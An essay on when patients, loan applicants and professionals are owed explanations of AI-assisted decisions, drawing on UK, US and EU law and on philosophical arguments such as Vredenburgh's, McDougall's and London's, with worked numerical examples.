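A doctor can't discuss every possible treatment, so somebody has to decide which alternatives are reasonable. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a man who had gone to hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him because she didn't consider them appropriate. He later died, and his family argued that she should have told him about them.

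The family lost. The Court held that professional practice determines whether an alternative treatment is reasonable, so a doctor may leave one out if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the judgement that it isn't. But *McCulloch* (2023), from Crown Office Chambers, explains that a doctor still can't mention only the treatments he or she prefers.

Suppose there are ten possible treatments for a cancer, and a doctor considers four of them reasonable, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion. She has to discuss all four, including the three she wouldn't recommend. The patient then chooses among them according to her own values, but the profession's values may have shaped the list. If doctors generally dismiss treatments with a survival rate below 75%, a patient who would accept 70% to keep her voice may never be told about a treatment that would let her do so. *McCulloch*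 protects her from the preferences of an individual doctor, but does little about preferences that most doctors share.

The surgeon whose model advised against an operation because of her inexperience also faces the question of whether she has to tell the patient. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996). Donna Johnson was injured in brain surgery for an aneurysm. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals (1994) reported trial evidence that the risk of a bad outcome was about 10% with a master surgeon, 15% on average and 20 to 30% with Dr Kokemoor, who had limited experience of the procedure.

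The appeal court thought the jury should not have heard that Kokemoor ought to have told Johnson about more experienced surgeons and referred her to one. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision. Its rule, as summarised in a note to the Wisconsin statutes on the legal website Justia, is that doctors must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would need to know. Under the same rule, when doctors' success rates differ substantially, a court may admit the statistics if such a person would consider them material.

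In a comment on Jessica Hullman's post, the reader who proposed the case of the inexperienced surgeon also asked for whom an AI decision is explainable. In that case, the patient has a better claim to the explanation than the surgeon, who can use it to decide whether to operate, because the patient can use it to choose someone else. If Johnson's risk was 25% with Kokemoor and 10% with a master surgeon, switching would have lowered her risk by 15 percentage points.

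### When a doctor may stay silent

*Montgomery* doesn't require a doctor to discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not know, or with one who is unconscious and needs urgent treatment. Under the therapeutic exception, often called therapeutic privilege, a doctor may also withhold a risk if he or she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health.

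The Court said that doctors may not use this exception to stop a patient from making a choice they consider against her best interests. Without that limit, the exception could easily defeat the rule, since a doctor who expects a patient to refuse a beneficial operation also expects the disclosure to harm her health.

Suppose a patient has an unstable heart, and the fright of hearing about a small surgical risk would raise her chance of a fatal heart attack by five percentage points. She would have the operation whether or not she was told. Another patient, if told of the same risk, would calmly consider it and decline an operation that would raise her chance of survival by five points. Telling either patient lowers her chance of survival by the same amount, but the doctor may stay silent only with the first.

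The same distinction follows from decision theory. The first patient's case violates an assumption of Good's theorem, because learning the fact changes what happens to her whatever she chooses. The second patient's case meets all the theorem's assumptions. She uses free information to serve her own values, and the loss appears only on a measure that omits some of those values. A hospital that hid a model's reasons because patients would reject the model's advice too often would be repeating McLellan's argument.

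The Court considered the objections that some patients would rather trust their doctors, that consultations are short, that doctors may become defensive, and that the outcome of lawsuits may become harder to predict. It gave practical answers to some of these. For example, it said that patients who have accepted a risk may be less inclined to blame the doctor later. Its more basic answer was that "respect for the dignity of patients requires no less", which would hold even if the practical answers were wrong.

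### The right to explanation

A loan applicant can't appeal to informed consent, because the bank makes the decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that she has a claim to an explanation on other grounds. Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what decision makers may do. A limit qualifies as a right if it meets three conditions:

1. It protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat.
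2. It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
3. Its costs are tolerable, in the sense that nobody could reasonably reject it.

The interest is "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around them, and challenge mistakes and unfair treatment. Vredenburgh thinks this matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C. used a complex, proprietary model to evaluate teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs because of it, and nobody could tell them why. They couldn't have known what to do differently, and they couldn't find out whether the model had made a mistake.

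For the second condition, Vredenburgh has to show that people need explanations and not just evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for but got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, realised that the test might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known how to interpret it. To contest a decision, they need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

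The obvious objection to the third condition is that a personal explanation for everybody would be expensive, while a cheap general one might be useless. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should explain their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts, such as caseworkers, who can help apply them. Her example is the Australian government's automated search for welfare debts, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. The algorithm calculates her income as $1,000 every fortnight and sends her a debt notice. Once she knows the rule, she can see the mistake without knowing how the software handled her file.

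*No right to an explanation* defends the opposite view, that in most cases and for most kinds of explanation there is no such right. The second condition seems the most vulnerable. Suppose a data error leads a bank to reject 200 people it should have approved. If explanations enable one in ten of them to notice the error, 20 get their loans, while an auditor who finds it can get loans for all 200. So a good audit may protect applicants from mistakes better than explanations do. But an audit doesn't help applicants the bank rejected correctly, who need to know what would have to change before they apply again.

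Vredenburgh's right to an explanation depends on whether people can generally use explanations to look after their own interests, not on whether explanations improve the bank's decisions. Other philosophers think an explanation can matter even to someone who can't use it. Robinson (2022), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, draws on work by Seth Lazar to suggest two reasons. Refusing to explain yourself to someone your decision affects may deny that they are your moral equal, and an explanation can show that you acted for the right reasons. Robinson doubts that an organisation can acknowledge someone as an equal in this way, since it has no attitude of respect to express.

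Software may be unable to satisfy the second. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the usual methods can't show a model's reasons because a black-box model has no recognisable concerns or beliefs for those reasons to belong to. If Graff is right, feature weights may help an applicant find a mistake, but they don't explain why the bank considers it acceptable to judge her this way, so somebody at the bank has to tell her.

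### Advice that already contains a ranking

A patient can receive a full account of the risks and still get advice based on someone else's priorities. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that medical AI could bring back the paternalism that informed consent was meant to end. Her main example was Watson for Oncology, which IBM marketed to help doctors choose cancer treatments. It colour-coded the options green, amber or red and ranked them by disease-free survival statistics. The ranking therefore applied the same aim, a longer life, to every patient, and nothing prompted doctors or patients to notice that this was a value judgement.

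In an invented example, surgery gives patients with a certain throat cancer the best chance of surviving five years but takes away their speech. Chemotherapy plus radiotherapy preserves speech but causes months of severe side effects. Radiotherapy alone avoids both harms. Each of three patients says how many percentage points of survival she would give up to keep her speech and how many to avoid the side effects. We subtract those points from the survival rate of each treatment that causes the harm.

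| | Five-year survival | Ana (speech 4, side effects 3) | Beth (speech 12, side effects 2) | Carol (speech 12, side effects 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 80 | **76** | 68 | 68 |
| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | 74 | 71 | **72** | 68 |
| Radiotherapy alone | 70 | 70 | 70 | **70** |

A tool that ranks by survival puts surgery first for all three, although it is the best choice only for Ana. Defenders of such tools usually say that a doctor can discuss the patient's values once the list is on the screen. McDougall thinks this makes those values secondary, because the patient is then reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's values. She wants "value-flexible" systems, which would ask Beth about speech and side effects first and then rank the treatments by her answers. That would help Beth more than an explanation of the training objective. If she learns that the tool maximises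 survival, she knows to be wary of its advice, but she still has to work out which treatment suits her.

*Should we be afraid of medical AI?* objects that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks what large datasets could do for personalised medicine, and fails to distinguish advice from decisions. More data about Beth's tumour would improve the survival estimates but wouldn't reveal how much she values her speech. The objection about advice is harder to dismiss, because Beth's doctor can ignore the ranking, and *McCulloch* requires the doctor to discuss every reasonable alternative, whatever colour the software gives it. But advice can still affect how people weigh their options. In Green and Chen's experiments, seeing a risk score made participants give more weight to risk and less to other aims.

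### The case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London thinks it is a mistake to insist that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually disproved this. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, London argues, it is more important to test whether something works than to explain why.

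Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease. A black-box model detects 95 of them, and a simpler model that doctors can follow detects 90. A hospital that insists on the simpler model will miss five more patients. London considers a general preference for simple models a lethal prejudice unless those patients get something in return.

This is a strong argument against making every model interpretable, but it assumes that the model is doing the right task. Even a perfect prediction of five-year survival doesn't determine which treatment Carol should have. She needs to know what the tool is meant to achieve, and telling her doesn't make the tool less accurate.

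London's discussion of a pneumonia model supports this. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients, which was correct because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But anyone who took the score to mean that these patients needed less care could have killed them. Other researchers treated the case as a reason to use models that people can inspect. London concludes that users must understand which question a model's data can answer, and that regulators should limit each system to tasks it has been tested for. So his argument is compatible with a duty to tell patients what a recommendation is for and how reliable it has been. It counts only against a duty to describe the model's inner workings when that would require a less accurate model.

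### Advice that a responsible person cannot review

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability on the grounds that clinicians may prefer it, even if it makes a system somewhat less accurate. A patient gets no benefit from an accurate system that her doctor won't use. And the doctor may have good reason not to use it, like the radiologist who is answerable for mistakes and can't check the software's reasoning.

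Suppose the radiologist makes 10 errors per 100 scans on her own, the software makes 6, and each error is a loss of 1 to the patient. The radiologist also loses 1 in blame for an error of her own, but 3 for an error she makes by following software she could not check. If she cares equally about both kinds of loss, the total loss is 10 × 2 = 20 when she works alone and 6 × 4 = 24 when she follows the software, so she works alone.

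Now suppose an explanation lets her review the advice, which brings the blame for an error back down to 1. She also rejects some good advice, so she makes 8 errors instead of 6. The total loss is 8 × 2 = 16, so she starts using the software. A researcher who compared the software's advice with and without explanations would report that explanations cause two extra errors per 100 scans. But in this hospital explanations prevent two errors per 100 scans, because she wouldn't use the software without them.

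The UK Supreme Court said in *Montgomery* that a doctor has to explain to the patient why she considers one option medically preferable. The radiologist can't do that if she knows only that the software recommended a biopsy. Her duty to the patient is a better argument for explaining the recommendation to her than fear of blame is. Fear of blame doesn't establish a duty to explain, because the hospital could get an even better result by accepting the blame for the software's errors itself.

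London could reply that the radiologist can cite the software's record, as she would for a drug that nobody fully understands. That is often a good enough reason to give a patient. It is less convincing when the case is unusual, such as when an implant obscures part of the scan, because the average record may not apply. A radiologist who has to sign the report can then reasonably refuse to rely on advice she can't examine.

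Not every explanation would let her examine it. Many are approximations that other software produces after the fact. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even these can improve users' understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. But if an approximation sounds plausible and misses what the model relied on, the radiologist can use it to justify her decision in her notes even though it doesn't protect her patient.

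In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman found a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The responsibility argument supports a similar distinction. A doctor who checks the advice against other evidence can answer for the decision even if she can't explain the model, but nobody can answer for it when the system acts alone.

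### What lenders must explain

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act have required banks in the United States to send rejected credit applicants an adverse-action notice with the main reasons. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), lenders usually list no more than four reasons, which must be the actual ones. But they don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can just write "length of employment".

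Congress wanted the notices to educate consumers, but a lender must give one even if the applicant is unlikely to learn anything from it. The duty also doesn't depend on whether notices improve lending.

A loan officer who reads "length of employment" doesn't know why the applicant has been in her job for only eight months, but the applicant does. If she lost her previous job for being trans, she can connect that with the rejection, tell the bank about it or take action against her former employer. The explanation can therefore be valuable to her even when it is nearly useless to the officer.

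They may not tell her how to get a loan, though. Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income, in thousands of dollars, to twice her years in her current job, and lends if the total is at least 50. She earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years, so she scores 46. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have qualified with an income of $44,000. If she moves to a new job at that salary, she loses her three years and scores only 44. If she stays for another year and gets a raise of $2,000, she scores 50. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender who wants to give more useful advice has to judge what is best for the applicant, which they call paternalism in the name of autonomy, and may have to collect more information about her life to do it.

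In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes the legal controversy over whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority,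 which weighs both sides' interests.

The Court tied this right to the customer's ability to express her view and contest the decision. She doesn't have to show that the assessment was wrong or that her challenge would succeed. However, the right covers only decisions that are essentially automated. The Court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant whose loan officer makes up their own mind may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than one whose officer always follows the score.

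Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people help make. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Most systems that recommend medical treatments fall outside the article, so patients must rely on the law of consent.

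Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*. Those new dates may not apply to Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties. A lender would need to check the amended text before relying on a delay.

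| Duty | Who receives the explanation | Does the duty depend on better decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | The patient | No, but compensation usually depends on whether the patient would have chosen differently |
| US adverse-action notice | The applicant | No |
| GDPR access right | The person whom the automated decision affects | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | No |

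None of these duties entitles the loan officer to an explanation. The officer's best legal claim comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to let the people who oversee them interpret their output correctly. That oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the officer's claim, unlike the applicant's, depends on the explanation's likely effect on the decision.
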